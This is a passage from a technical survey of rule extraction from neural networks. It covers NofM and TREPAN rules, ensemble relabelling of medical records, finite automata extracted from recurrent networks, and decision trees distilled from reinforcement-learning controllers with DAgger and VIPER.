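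The extracted promoter rules were much looser than the experts' rules. They confirmed that the bases in the original rules were important, but no longer required all of them to match. They also showed where a change matters most. In one rule for the minus-10 site, for example, a T at a certain position counts strongly in favour, while a G or an A there prevents the rule from applying. The conformation rules disappeared, so a promoter needed only the two sites.

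Towell and Shavlik admitted that the result was still somewhat murky. Four of the eight rules for the two sites remained weighted sums that NofM could not simplify. A biologist could still read these sums, unlike the network's 3,000 or so links, and Towell and Shavlik pointed out that biologists already used a very similar notation, the weight matrix.

### Why the simpler rules kept their accuracy

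To measure generalisation, Towell and Shavlik divided each data set into ten parts. They trained on eight, used one to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining one, rotating the parts until each had served as test data. They repeated this procedure eleven times.

On test examples, NofM's rules made no more errors than the networks they came from. Subset's rules made significantly more errors than the networks on both tasks. NofM also did better on the promoter test examples than EITHER, a program that revises expert rules without a network. EITHER did slightly better on the training examples.

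Towell and Shavlik proposed that NofM could discard so much of the network without losing accuracy because the network had overfitted. Even the enlarged promoter data that Craven and Shavlik used a few years later had only 468 examples, far fewer than the network had links. If three links have weights of 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, the differences may be due to a handful of examples. Averaging the weights removes these differences, and removing links with small weights also removes any chance patterns the network had learned there.

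Two observations support this explanation. First, the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller for NofM's rules than for the networks, as expected if the rules had overfitted less. Second, in earlier tests the rules had been significantly more accurate than the networks on both tasks. After Towell and Shavlik modified the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules hardly changed, and the difference was no longer significant.

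Rules that outperform their network are useful in practice, but their advantage can also mean that the network was poorly trained. The studies Zhou cites as showing this advantage include a longer paper by Towell and Shavlik. Simplifying a network does not by itself improve accuracy, since Subset simplified the same networks as NofM and made them less accurate. NofM's improvement seems to have come from treating links of similar weight as equal and then readjusting the biases.

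NofM can be used in only a narrow range of cases because it depends on units that keep the meanings the expert rules gave them. Towell and Shavlik said that networks started from random weights violate its assumptions. Most medical data have no set of expert rules to start from.

### What TREPAN adds to an ordinary tree learner

TREPAN avoids this restriction because it uses only the network's outputs. Its trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, but the difference might be due to TREPAN's M-of-N tests, which C4.5 does not use. Craven and Shavlik therefore included ID2-of-3, which also grows trees with M-of-N tests but learns from the recorded labels.

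| Task | Examples | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Share of the network's lead over C4.5 that TREPAN kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 74.6% | 81.8% | 80% |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 87.8% | 90.8% | 53% |
| Promoters | 468 | 83.5% | 87.6% | 52% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 90.9% | 91.4% | 29% |

ID2-of-3 was less accurate than TREPAN on every task and less accurate than C4.5 on two of them, so M-of-N tests alone do not account for TREPAN's results. TREPAN's advantage over both learners was statistically significant on every task except promoters.

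The last column shows how much of the network's accuracy lead over C4.5 the extracted tree kept. On heart disease, the network was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than C4.5, and TREPAN's tree was 10.8 points more accurate, which is 80% of the lead. On protein-coding DNA, with 20,000 examples, the network led by only 3.8 points and the tree kept 1.1 of them. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in more than size. But a tree learner plausibly benefits most from a network's answers when it has few examples of its own.

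On the large data set, the benefit was instead a tree that a biologist could read in a few minutes. C4.5's trees had 155 internal nodes on average, while TREPAN's had ten and were slightly more accurate.

TREPAN's way of building a test explains some of this compactness. It starts with the single condition that best separates the classes. It then tries adding another condition, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. For example, it could move from "at least 1 of {chest pain}" to "at least 1 of {chest pain, high blood pressure}" or to "at least 2 of {chest pain, high blood pressure}". It continues as long as the separation improves. A single node can therefore express a test that would take C4.5 several nodes.

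The other reason is that TREPAN can generate as many cases as it needs. In these experiments, it was set to turn a node into a leaf only when the chance that fewer than 95% of cases there belonged to one class was below 5%. Reaching that confidence takes about 59 cases if they all have the same class, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. A tree learner with records of 303 patients will rarely have 59 left at a node four levels down.

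### Relabelling patient records with an ensemble

Zhou and Jiang applied a similar idea to medical diagnosis in C4.5 Rule-PANE, whose rule sets for other tasks appeared in Vilone and Longo's comparison. PANE stands for "preceded by artificial neural ensemble". An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, whose answers are combined by a vote. Onaci, Vidrighin and colleagues, in *Enhancing Classifiers through Neural Network Ensembles*, rebuilt the method and explained why a single network may not be enough. Small changes in the training data can produce a very different network, with different errors on new patients. A vote among several networks is steadier and usually more accurate. An ensemble is even harder to understand than one network, but this doesn't matter when the rules replace the ensemble.

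Zhou and Jiang trained the ensemble by bagging, which gives each network its own sample of the records, drawn at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set. Some records appear several times and others not at all. For *n* records, the chance that a given record is missing from a sample is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is close to 37% for any data set of reasonable size. Each network therefore trains on about 63% of the records, and the rest can be used to detect overfitting during training.

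After training, the ensemble relabels the training set by vote. The method can then generate extra patients with random values and have the ensemble label them too. A standard rule learner, C4.5 Rule, then learns from the relabelled and generated cases together. *NeC4.5* (Zhou and Jiang, 2004) uses the same procedure to grow a C4.5 decision tree, and reports that such trees can generalise better than C4.5 trees grown from the original labels.

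Onaci and colleagues ran their version with 11 networks on four medical data sets and one about cars. They trained on 80% of each data set, tested on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 100 runs. In the following comparison they added no generated cases, so any improvement came from relabelling alone. The figures are error rates on test cases.

| Task | Records | C4.5 on recorded labels | C4.5 on the ensemble's labels | Ensemble | Share of the ensemble's lead that the tree kept |
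|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorder | 345 | 39.4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 65% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 26.6% | 24.9% | 23.7% | 60% |
| Heart disease (five classes) | 303 | 47.4% | 45.6% | 42.0% | 34% |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 5.8% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 28% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 8.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% | 20% |

Relabelling made the tree more accurate on all five tasks. On diabetes, its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 75.1%, compared with 76.3% for the ensemble. PART, which learns rules instead of trees, also improved on all five tasks, with its accuracy on diabetes rising from 72.9% to 74.9%.

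These gains are modest. A fifth of the diabetes data is about 154 patients, so the relabelled tree diagnosed two or three more of them correctly. On breast cancer the gain was about one patient per test set, and the evidence for it is weak. Onaci and colleagues ran three series of experiments, each with its own unmodified C4.5 trees for comparison. Those trees had error rates of 5.8%, 5.2% and 5.5% on breast cancer, so chance alone changed the error rate about as much as relabelling did. On diabetes the three baselines were within 0.1 points of one another, while relabelling gained between 1.0 and 1.7 points. The diabetes result therefore looks solid, even though the paper reports no significance tests.

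Generated cases reduced the errors further. Zhou and Jiang found that the best number was three times the size of the original training set, whereas Onaci and colleagues usually got the best results with four or five times. The relative improvement was as much as 70% on cars, but on diabetes the gain was at most little more than one percentage point. They also said that somebody has to find the right number by hand for each data set. If that person uses the test results to choose it, the rules will seem more accurate than they will be for new patients.

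Onaci and colleagues also tried boosting, in which each new network is trained with more emphasis on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. On the car data, the boosted ensemble was wrong on only 2.4% of test cases, but the tree trained on its labels was wrong on 20.3%, more than twice the error rate of a tree trained on the recorded labels. An accurate network therefore does not guarantee an accurate rule model. The researchers attributed the tree's poor result to a lack of variety, because a single network was already so accurate on this task that boosting stopped after one or two. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because an ensemble with so few errors on new cases probably put few wrong labels into the training set.

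Onaci and colleagues concluded that their method keeps the rules comprehensible, but they did not report the size of the trees. Vilone and Longo obtained very long rule sets with C4.5Rule-PANE, so these trees may also have been too large to read. A hospital that wants readable rules may have to shorten them and then measure accuracy again.

### Does relabelling work by removing noise?

Zhou and Jiang suggested that relabelled data may be better than the original because the ensemble has removed "bad ingredients" such as noise. The experiments on medical records cannot confirm this, because nobody knows which recorded diagnoses are wrong. When an ensemble disagrees with 24% of the diabetes labels, the labels may be wrong, the ensemble may be wrong, or patients with the same measurements may differ in whether they have diabetes.

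In the car data, correcting wrong labels seems unlikely to explain all of the improvement from relabelling. Relabelling cut C4.5's error rate by 1.7 points and PART's from 4.9% to 3.3%, yet at most about 0.7% of the car labels can be random errors. Random errors can't be predicted, so a model's measured error rate cannot, on average, fall below their share of the test labels, and the bagged ensemble disagreed with only 0.7% of those labels. The ensemble's labels may also be easier to learn from, for instance because they vary more regularly from case to case. However, the improvement on the car data almost vanished when Onaci and colleagues weighted the networks' votes by accuracy.

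*Rule generation from neural networks* (Fu, 1994) provides more direct evidence about noise. Fu translated trained networks into rules using a procedure formally proven sound, and found that the rules performed better than a decision tree under noisy conditions. The rules came from the network's weights and not from relabelled cases, so the finding concerns networks as noise filters more than any one extraction method. It is consistent with the network smoothing over scattered errors before the rules are written.

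### A worked example with 200 wrong labels

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records, each labelled with one of two diagnoses, and a random 200 of the labels are wrong. If a network trained on these records misdiagnoses 50 of the patients, relabelling the records with the network's answers reduces the number of wrong labels from 200 to 50.

The network does not simply leave 50 of the old errors in place. If its mistakes are unrelated to the clerks' mistakes, it is wrong about 5% of the 200 bad records, which is 10, and about 5% of the 800 good ones, which is 40. Relabelling therefore corrects 190 labels and spoils 40:

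200 − 190 + 40 = 50.

Relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels when the network's error rate on the training records, measured against the true diagnoses, is lower than the share of wrong labels in those records. If all the original labels were correct, relabelling could only add errors, and any benefit would have to come from something else, such as generated cases.

The 50 new errors differ in kind from the 200 old ones. The clerks' mistakes are scattered, so a patient with a wrong label usually resembles patients with correct labels, and a tree learner can override the mistake by following the majority. Suppose all the patients who reach a leaf have the same true diagnosis, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. The leaf gets the wrong diagnosis only if most of its labels are wrong.

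| Records in the leaf | Chance that most labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 0.04% |

Random errors soon stop mattering as the number of records in each leaf grows. The network's errors don't cancel out in this way, because it always gives the same answer for the same measurements. For example, it might miss the disease in nearly all young patients with high blood sugar. Most labels in the part of the tree where those patients end up will then be wrong, so the majority vote will be wrong too. If the hospital collects 10,000 records and has the same network label them, about 500 labels will be wrong, concentrated on the same kinds of patient, and the tree will learn to misdiagnose those patients more reliably than before.

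The table also shows roughly when relabelling is worthwhile. A tree learned from the recorded labels, with five records in each leaf, would get about 6% of its leaves wrong, which is close to the network's 5%. The network's labels are therefore better when leaves are smaller than this, and the recorded labels are better when they are larger. This is a simplification, because noise also leads a tree learner to choose worse tests, which favours relabelling even where the leaves are large. Relabelling helps most when records are few, errors are frequent, and the pattern is complicated enough to need many small leaves. As the number of records grows, a tree learned from the original labels can keep getting closer to the truth, provided the errors are random, while a tree learned from the network's labels can only get closer to the network.

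Generated cases add data to the tree's leaves, so the tree copies the network more exactly. But the network labels all of these cases, so the tree still reproduces the network's errors.

### When the network has memorised the noise

The example assumed that the network had not learned the clerks' mistakes. A network with enough weights can instead memorise all 1,000 recorded labels, including the 200 wrong ones. Relabelling then changes nothing, because the network's predictions for the training records match the recorded labels. Generated cases make the problem worse, because an invented patient who closely resembles a mislabelled one will probably receive the same wrong diagnosis. A single mislabelled record then becomes a small cluster, large enough for a tree learner to build a rule from.

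A network could diagnose most new patients correctly and still repeat every mistake in its training set, because few new patients resemble the mislabelled records closely enough to be affected. The hospital can find out whether relabelling has helped by having experts re-examine some training records where the network's label matches the clerk's and some where it doesn't.

Bagging alone offers little protection against wrong labels if the networks memorise them, even though each network's training sample omits about 37% of the records. Suppose that each of 11 networks memorises every label in its sample and gives the correct diagnosis for all other patients. A wrong label then survives the vote if at least six of the networks were trained on it. Each network has a 63% chance of having been trained on it, so the label survives about 82% of the time, and around 164 of the 200 wrong labels would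 remain.

Stopping training early helps more. Onaci and colleagues tested each network during training on the records left out of its sample, and stopped when its error on them had not changed for five passes through the data. A network that starts to memorise records does not improve on those it has not seen, so this rule tends to end training before the network has memorised much. The method Towell and Shavlik used in 1991 works the same way, holding back a tenth of the data to decide when to stop.

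None of these precautions removes a systematic mistake like the one at the bank's branch. If one clinic consistently records a harmless condition as a disease, the held-back records contain the same error, so testing on them seems to confirm what the network has learned.

### Measuring accuracy when the test labels are noisy too

Patient records used for testing usually come from the same source as those used for training, and so contain the same share of errors. For a task with two classes, let *e* be the true error rate of the rules and *η* the share of test labels that are wrong at random. The error rate that the hospital measures is then, on average,

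*η* + (1 − 2*η*)*e*.

With 20% of labels wrong, perfect rules appear to be wrong on 20% of patients. Rules with a true error rate of 5% appear to have an error rate of 23%, and rules with a true error rate of 10% appear to have one of 26%. The order is still correct, but the difference shrinks from five points to three, which chance variation can easily hide on a test set of 60 or 150 patients. This may be one reason why gains on medical data look small.

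Systematic errors in the test labels can reverse the ranking of rules. If a clinic habitually makes the same diagnostic mistake, rules that have learned the mistake agree with its faulty labels and score higher than rules that diagnose its patients correctly. A hospital that plans to use extracted rules therefore needs some test cases whose diagnoses it has checked independently, even if it can check only a few hundred.

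## Automata extracted from recurrent networks and tested on longer inputs

Doubtful labels make it hard to measure the accuracy of medical rules, but researchers who work with artificial languages don't have this problem. A language here is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row, and its definition determines whether a string of any length belongs to it. A researcher can therefore train a network on short strings, extract a rule model from it, and test both on strings a hundred times longer.

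The rule model in these studies is nearly always a finite automaton, extracted in some cases for replacement and in others for explanation.

### An automaton and a recurrent network for the same task

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and in a deterministic one the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. Four states are enough for the language without three 0s in a row:

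| State | Meaning | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | No 0 at the end | B | A | Yes |
| B | One 0 at the end | C | A | Yes |
| C | Two 0s at the end | D | A | Yes |
| D | Three 0s in a row have occurred | D | D | No |

On 10010, the automaton starts in A, moves through A, B, C and A, and ends in B, so it accepts the string. On 10001, it reaches D at the fourth symbol and stays there, so it rejects the string.

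A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time, but what it carries from step to step is a list of real numbers, the hidden state. At each step, the same function *f* combines the old hidden state *h* with the new symbol *x*:

*hₜ* = *f*(*hₜ₋₁*, *xₜ*).

After the last symbol, the network accepts the string if one chosen unit has a value above 0.5. The experiments of the 1990s mostly used second-order networks, in which each weight applies to the product of a hidden unit's value and an input unit's value. Since only the input unit for the current symbol is on, each symbol in effect has its own set of weights, much as it has its own column in the automaton's table.

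### Extraction by grouping hidden states

Over many strings, the hidden states of a well-trained network tend to form clusters, and each cluster may correspond to one state of an automaton. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, used this idea to extract automata. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the procedure in detail:

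1. Divide the range of each hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into *q* equal intervals. With *N* units, this gives *q*^*N* cells.
2. Find the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state, and make it the automaton's start state.
3. Feed the network each possible symbol and note which cell the hidden state moves to. A new cell becomes a new state of the automaton. A known cell only adds a transition.
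4. Repeat this from every new state, always using the hidden state that first entered its cell, until no transition is missing.
5. Merge all states that no further input could tell apart.

Omlin and Giles illustrate this with two hidden units and *q* = 3, which gives nine cells. The search reaches only six of them, and merging reduces these to the four states in the table above.

Different values of *q* can give different automata. Omlin and Giles discarded every automaton that misclassified any training string and chose the smallest of the rest, because they expected larger automata to have overfitted the training strings. This selection method needs no test data, so all the labelled strings can be used for training.

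### Error rates on unseen and longer strings

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried the method on a language they had not looked at beforehand. A program generated a random ten-state automaton and used it to label 1,000 short strings. They trained four networks, and three learned all the strings. Several values of *q* produced the same ten-state automaton, while others produced different and usually very large ones. They correctly guessed that the ten-state automaton was the one the program had generated.

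They then tested the networks on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. The networks made errors, usually on fewer than 1% of the strings. The automaton made none, and could make none on longer strings either, because it was identical to the one that had defined the language. Giles and colleagues pointed out that people could now use the automaton without the network, which is replacement use.

Omlin and Giles measured the difference more systematically, again using a random ten-state automaton to label the strings. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on each of five training sets, and compared the networks with the smallest automata that fitted the training strings. The figures are average error rates.

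| Training strings | Networks, up to 15 symbols | Automata, up to 15 symbols | Networks, 100 symbols | Automata, 100 symbols | Networks, 1,000 symbols | Automata, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.61% | 0.02% | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.07% | 1.35% | 7.68% | 0.92% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 26.23% | 12.00% | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 48.50% | 38.52% | 47.47% | 37.38% |
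| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 61.17% | 42.91% | 60.24% | 41.70% |

With 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified about one in 22 of the longest strings, and the automata about one in 5,000. Omlin and Giles wrote that the smallest consistent automaton always outperformed the network. On these averages, that is true in every comparison but one, a near tie (38.19% against 38.09%). Extraction could not make up for a lack of training data. With 100 training strings or fewer, the automata misclassified well over a third of the test strings, too many to be of practical use.

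### Why the automaton does better on long strings

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute the networks' decline on long strings to unstable internal states. The hidden units' activation functions never reach exactly 0 or 1, so each step passes a slightly inaccurate value to the next.

A simplified network with one hidden unit shows how this leads to errors. Its task is to accept every string that contains at least one 1. The unit starts at 0, jumps to 0.9 whenever the network reads a 1, and loses 1% of its value whenever the network reads a 0. After a 1 and fourteen 0s, the unit is at 0.78, well above the acceptance threshold of 0.5, so a test on all strings of up to 15 symbols would not reveal the fault. The unit first falls below the threshold after 59 consecutive 0s, when it reaches 0.497 and the network rejects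 a string that it should accept.

Extraction with *q* = 2 removes the fault. The start state lies in the lower cell, and a 1 moves the unit to 0.9, in the upper cell. From there, a 0 gives 0.891, still in the upper cell, so the procedure records a loop and stops. The resulting automaton has two states and is correct on strings of any length. It never drifts because each step ends exactly in one of those states.

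As an explanation, the same automaton is wrong because it does not show that the network fails after 59 zeros. With 200 intervals instead of two, every 0 would move the unit into a new interval until it fell below the threshold, and the procedure would find the fault. But the automaton would need 60 states, most of them only to count zeros. The two-state automaton is the better choice for replacing this network, but an audit requires the 60-state one or at least a warning about long runs of zeros.

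The same choice arises with the networks that Omlin and Giles trained. Their best automata were almost never wrong on strings of 1,000 symbols, while the networks were wrong on 4.59%, so the two must have disagreed on about 4.6% of these strings, and the network was wrong in nearly all of those cases. The automata were excellent replacements, but a reader could learn almost nothing from them about when the networks failed. Larger automata from the same networks also fitted all the training strings, but were wrong on 4.41% of the longest strings. They may have reproduced more of the networks' errors, but Omlin and Giles measured only accuracy, and similar error rates don't prove that the errors were the same.

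In the table, the networks' error rates rise sharply between the short strings and those of 100 symbols, then hardly change up to 1,000, probably because some symbols cancel earlier drift. In the one-unit network, every 1 resets the value to 0.9, and a random string seldom contains 59 zeros in a row.

Some networks do not drift. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, reported networks that, given enough training examples, correctly recognised strings of any length. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how networks come to generalise in this way. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on all strings of up to ten symbols to output whether the number of 1s read so far was odd. At every pass through the data, they extracted an automaton in which two strings shared a state only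 if they led to the same hidden state.

The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate state for every string, in effect a memorised list. States began to merge when the training error reached zero. Once the number of states had become finite, the network was right on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If two strings need the same answer whatever follows them, and the network is already right about one, moving the other's hidden state closer to it reduces the error. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible continuation.

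This happened only with enough training strings and small enough initial weights. Otherwise the network kept its memorised tree and did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. When the merging does occur, an automaton can be both fully accurate and fully faithful, because the network makes no errors that a faithful automaton would have to copy.

### Resistance to drift is not noise robustness

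The training labels were correct in all these experiments. An automaton's states are exact, so it does not drift, but exact states do not protect it against wrong labels.

The selection rule of Omlin and Giles makes automata especially vulnerable to such labels. Suppose the string 10001 is wrongly labelled as acceptable in the training set for the language without three 0s in a row. Omlin and Giles trained each network until it classified every training string correctly, so a successful network would have to learn the mistake. The rule would then discard the correct four-state automaton, because it rejects 10001 and so doesn't fit the training set. Any automaton that passed would always misclassify at least this string.

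To make the method robust to noise, the experimenter would have to stop training earlier and accept an automaton that gets a few training strings wrong. That would be suitable if the automaton were meant to replace the network, but not if it were meant to explain a network that accepts 10001.

### Finding a network's failures by asking it questions

*Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a review of the field, presents extraction as a way to understand recurrent networks. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L* for this purpose, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, requests a string on which it fails.

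With a trained network as the teacher, membership queries are easy, because the network only has to classify the string. Equivalence queries are hard, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rough automaton by grouping the network's hidden states, beginning with a single group. They compare it with the automaton that L* proposes. When the comparison exposes a conflict, they run the strings in question through the network:

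- If L*'s automaton is wrong about the network, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample.
- If the rough automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its groups in two and starts the comparison again.

The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, and every state in the final automaton reflects the network's actual behaviour. However, agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either one matches the network on all strings.

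This method works on much larger networks than the older fixed-grid procedure does. Weiss and colleagues also tried the older procedure, with *q* = 2, on networks trained on ten-state languages. The grid had 2^50 cells for even the smallest networks, and after 1,000 seconds the procedure had produced incomplete automata, often with more than 60,000 states. In a wider test on 54 random languages, with a limit of 30 seconds each, their own method recovered the network's training language exactly in 36 cases.

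Other networks had learned something different from what their test scores suggested. One, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues called such cases "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores on large test sets.

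### How the correct automaton would hide the failures

Another of their networks was trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with any letters scattered among them, such as "a1b2234c5". It classified all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly.

After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the automaton for exactly this language. The search found 85 seconds later that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. It then found more such strings. The network accepted "blw11" and "drxr11" but rejected "dnm11" and "hu11", and no simple rule separates the two groups. After 400 seconds, the search had still not finished. L*'s automaton then had 118 states and agreed with the network on all the training strings and on more than 99.9% of the strings sampled at each length.

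If the aim is to replace the network, the extraction should have stopped after 9.5 seconds, when the proposed automaton was small and correct on every possible string. Everything the method learned afterwards made it larger and less accurate.

Stopping there would have been a serious mistake if the automaton was meant to explain the network, and the usual fidelity test would not have revealed it. The network and the correct automaton both classified all 2,000 held-out test strings correctly, so their 100% agreement would have suggested that the network had learned the intended rule. Zero disagreements in 2,000 random strings are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 0.15%, and even that limit applies only to strings like those in the test set. Weiss and colleagues found the failures because they searched for disagreements instead of relying on a random sample.

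The 118-state automaton is hardly a readable explanation either. L* did worse on the email network, where it proposed a 134-state automaton that agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what that network had learned. In such cases an auditor may learn more from the automaton for the intended language and a list of strings that the network classifies differently.

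### How often extraction succeeds

Researchers often test extraction on the seven Tomita grammars, which define simple languages over 0 and 1 that differ in difficulty. The first accepts only strings of 1s. The fourth accepts any string without three 0s in a row. The fifth accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, so changing any one symbol of an accepted string causes it to be rejected.

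In 1994, Kolen argued that extraction from recurrent networks would be unreliable because two nearly equal hidden states can move far apart as the network reads more input. If both lie in the same cell, the same symbol may lead from that cell to two different ones, and a deterministic network will appear to behave randomly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this by training second-order networks from many random initial hidden states. They grouped the hidden states with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and found that the initial state made very little difference to the extracted automata.

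Part of this stability comes from Wang and colleagues keeping only the most frequent transition where a cluster led to several others on the same symbol. This is sensible if the automaton will replace the network, because rare transitions are often errors, but risky if it is meant to explain the network, because those transitions may be the network's failures. They also found that a network's size and training time strongly affected its own performance on long strings but had only a limited effect on extraction. Even incorrect automata, extracted from networks too small for the task, sometimes outperformed those networks on long strings.

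Extraction was less reliable across other types of network. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained five types on all seven grammars and counted how often the extracted automaton matched the correct one exactly. For most types, exact matches became rarer as the grammars became more complex. On the hardest grammars, second-order networks and one related type did much better than the rest, and several of the more complicated types failed.

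By contrast, Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven grammars, each in under two seconds, from GRUs, a widely used type of network that was also among the five in the 2018 comparison. The extraction method may not be the only reason for the difference, because they used only networks that were already at least 99.9% accurate on held-out strings.

The 2018 success rate is also suited to judging replacement but not explanation, because it compares the automaton with the grammar, not the network. If a network has learned a slightly wrong rule and the method extracts that rule exactly, the result counts as a failure. A low success rate therefore can't show whether training or extraction went wrong.

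### Recent work

L* tries every symbol of the alphabet in every state, which is impractical when the alphabet is large and impossible when the inputs are real numbers, such as sensor readings. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) instead records runs of the network, arranges them in a tree and merges the tree's states to produce an automaton that can handle an infinite alphabet.

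Some work still extracts automata to replace a network rather than to interpret it. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), for example, groups a network's hidden states to build transducers, which are automata that produce an output string as they read an input.

Transformers fit this approach less well. According to *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025), researchers in 2024 extracted finite automata from transformers by treating them as black boxes and approximating how their state changes from one symbol to the next. Van Rossem and Saxe point out that a transformer has no recurrent step through which merged states could lead back to earlier ones. When they trained a small transformer on modular subtraction, they found no clear merging in its hidden states, although its attention patterns did merge.

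## Decision trees that take over from neural controllers

A controller's mistakes affect the inputs it receives next, whereas an automaton's wrong answer on one test string has no effect on the next string. If a network steers a car too far to the left, the next camera image shows a different stretch of road, and the network has to steer from there. The same applies to a tree that replaces the network, so the tree can agree with the network on almost every input and still crash the car.

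A controller follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state the controller may meet. In cart-pole, a standard exercise, a moving cart has to balance an upright pole. The state consists of four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation), and the action is a push to the left or right. Engineers often train networks for such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its weights to increase its total reward. There is usually no list of correct actions, so performance is measured by the total reward over a run, or episode, instead of by accuracy. Generalisation then means earning reward in new episodes or new surroundings.

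### How small disagreements add up

A tree fitted to a record of the states a network passes through and the actions it takes often fails to copy the network's policy. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why. The records cover only states that the network reaches by acting well. Once the tree acts differently, it may reach a state unlike any in the records, where its action is little better than a guess and may lead to a state even less like them.

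If a tree disagrees with the network it copies on a share *ε* of the recorded states, it can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes on average over *T* steps. Suppose a tree has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step until it makes one, and gets every later step wrong. It makes about 5 mistakes on average in 100 steps and about 19 in 200, so doubling the run nearly quadruples the mistakes. If the tree could recover at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Fidelity of 99.9% on the network's own states is therefore weak evidence that the tree can take over.

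Ross and colleagues saw this happen in two video games. In a racing game, they trained a simple linear model on a human driver's steering. Recording more laps did not make the model fall off the track less often, because the laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a model trained to copy a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped well before reaching them, so the records did not show how to get over an obstacle from close up.

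Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. It trains a first copy on the expert's records, lets the copy play, and asks the expert what it would have done in each state the copy reached. It adds these answers to the data, trains a new copy, and repeats. After 15 rounds, the racing model never fell off the track. Like TREPAN, DAgger obtains labels for new cases, but its cases are states the copy reached during play.

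Compounding disagreement between the tree and the network is a problem mainly when the tree replaces the network, because a tree that only explains the network doesn't affect which state comes next. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) still uses DAgger to build a tree that only describes an agent's behaviour. The additional states DAgger collects may be useful for explaining how the agent would react after being pushed off its usual path.

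### How VIPER weights mistakes by their cost

DAgger counts all disagreements equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) illustrates the drawback with a car near the edge of a cliff, where a wrong turn matters far more than on open ground.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly. It uses two quantities that many reinforcement learning methods estimate anyway. *V*(*s*) is the total reward to expect from state *s* if the network stays in control. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect if the controller takes action *a* in state *s* and the network takes over afterwards. The weight of a state is

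*V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*),

which is the loss from choosing the worst possible action there. If the pole is about to fall, pushing the wrong way might forfeit the remaining 150 points, so the state has a weight of 150. If the pole is upright and still, a wrong push might cost 1 point because the next push can correct it. VIPER works as follows:

1. It runs the current policy for several episodes and records the states. In the first round this policy is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
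2. It labels every recorded state with the network's action and adds it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a sample from all the data, in which each state's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
4. It fits a tree to the sample with CART, a standard tree learner.
5. After the last round, it tests all the trees and keeps the best one.

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a case in which choosing a policy by its fidelity gives the wrong one. A player starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward is behind a door near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The best policy is to walk left and go through the door. A policy that always walks left matches the best one at every step except the door, so it earns nothing. A policy that always walks right differs from the best one at every step but the last, yet it earns almost the maximum. Always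 walking right is therefore a much better replacement for the best policy, though it doesn't describe what the best policy does.

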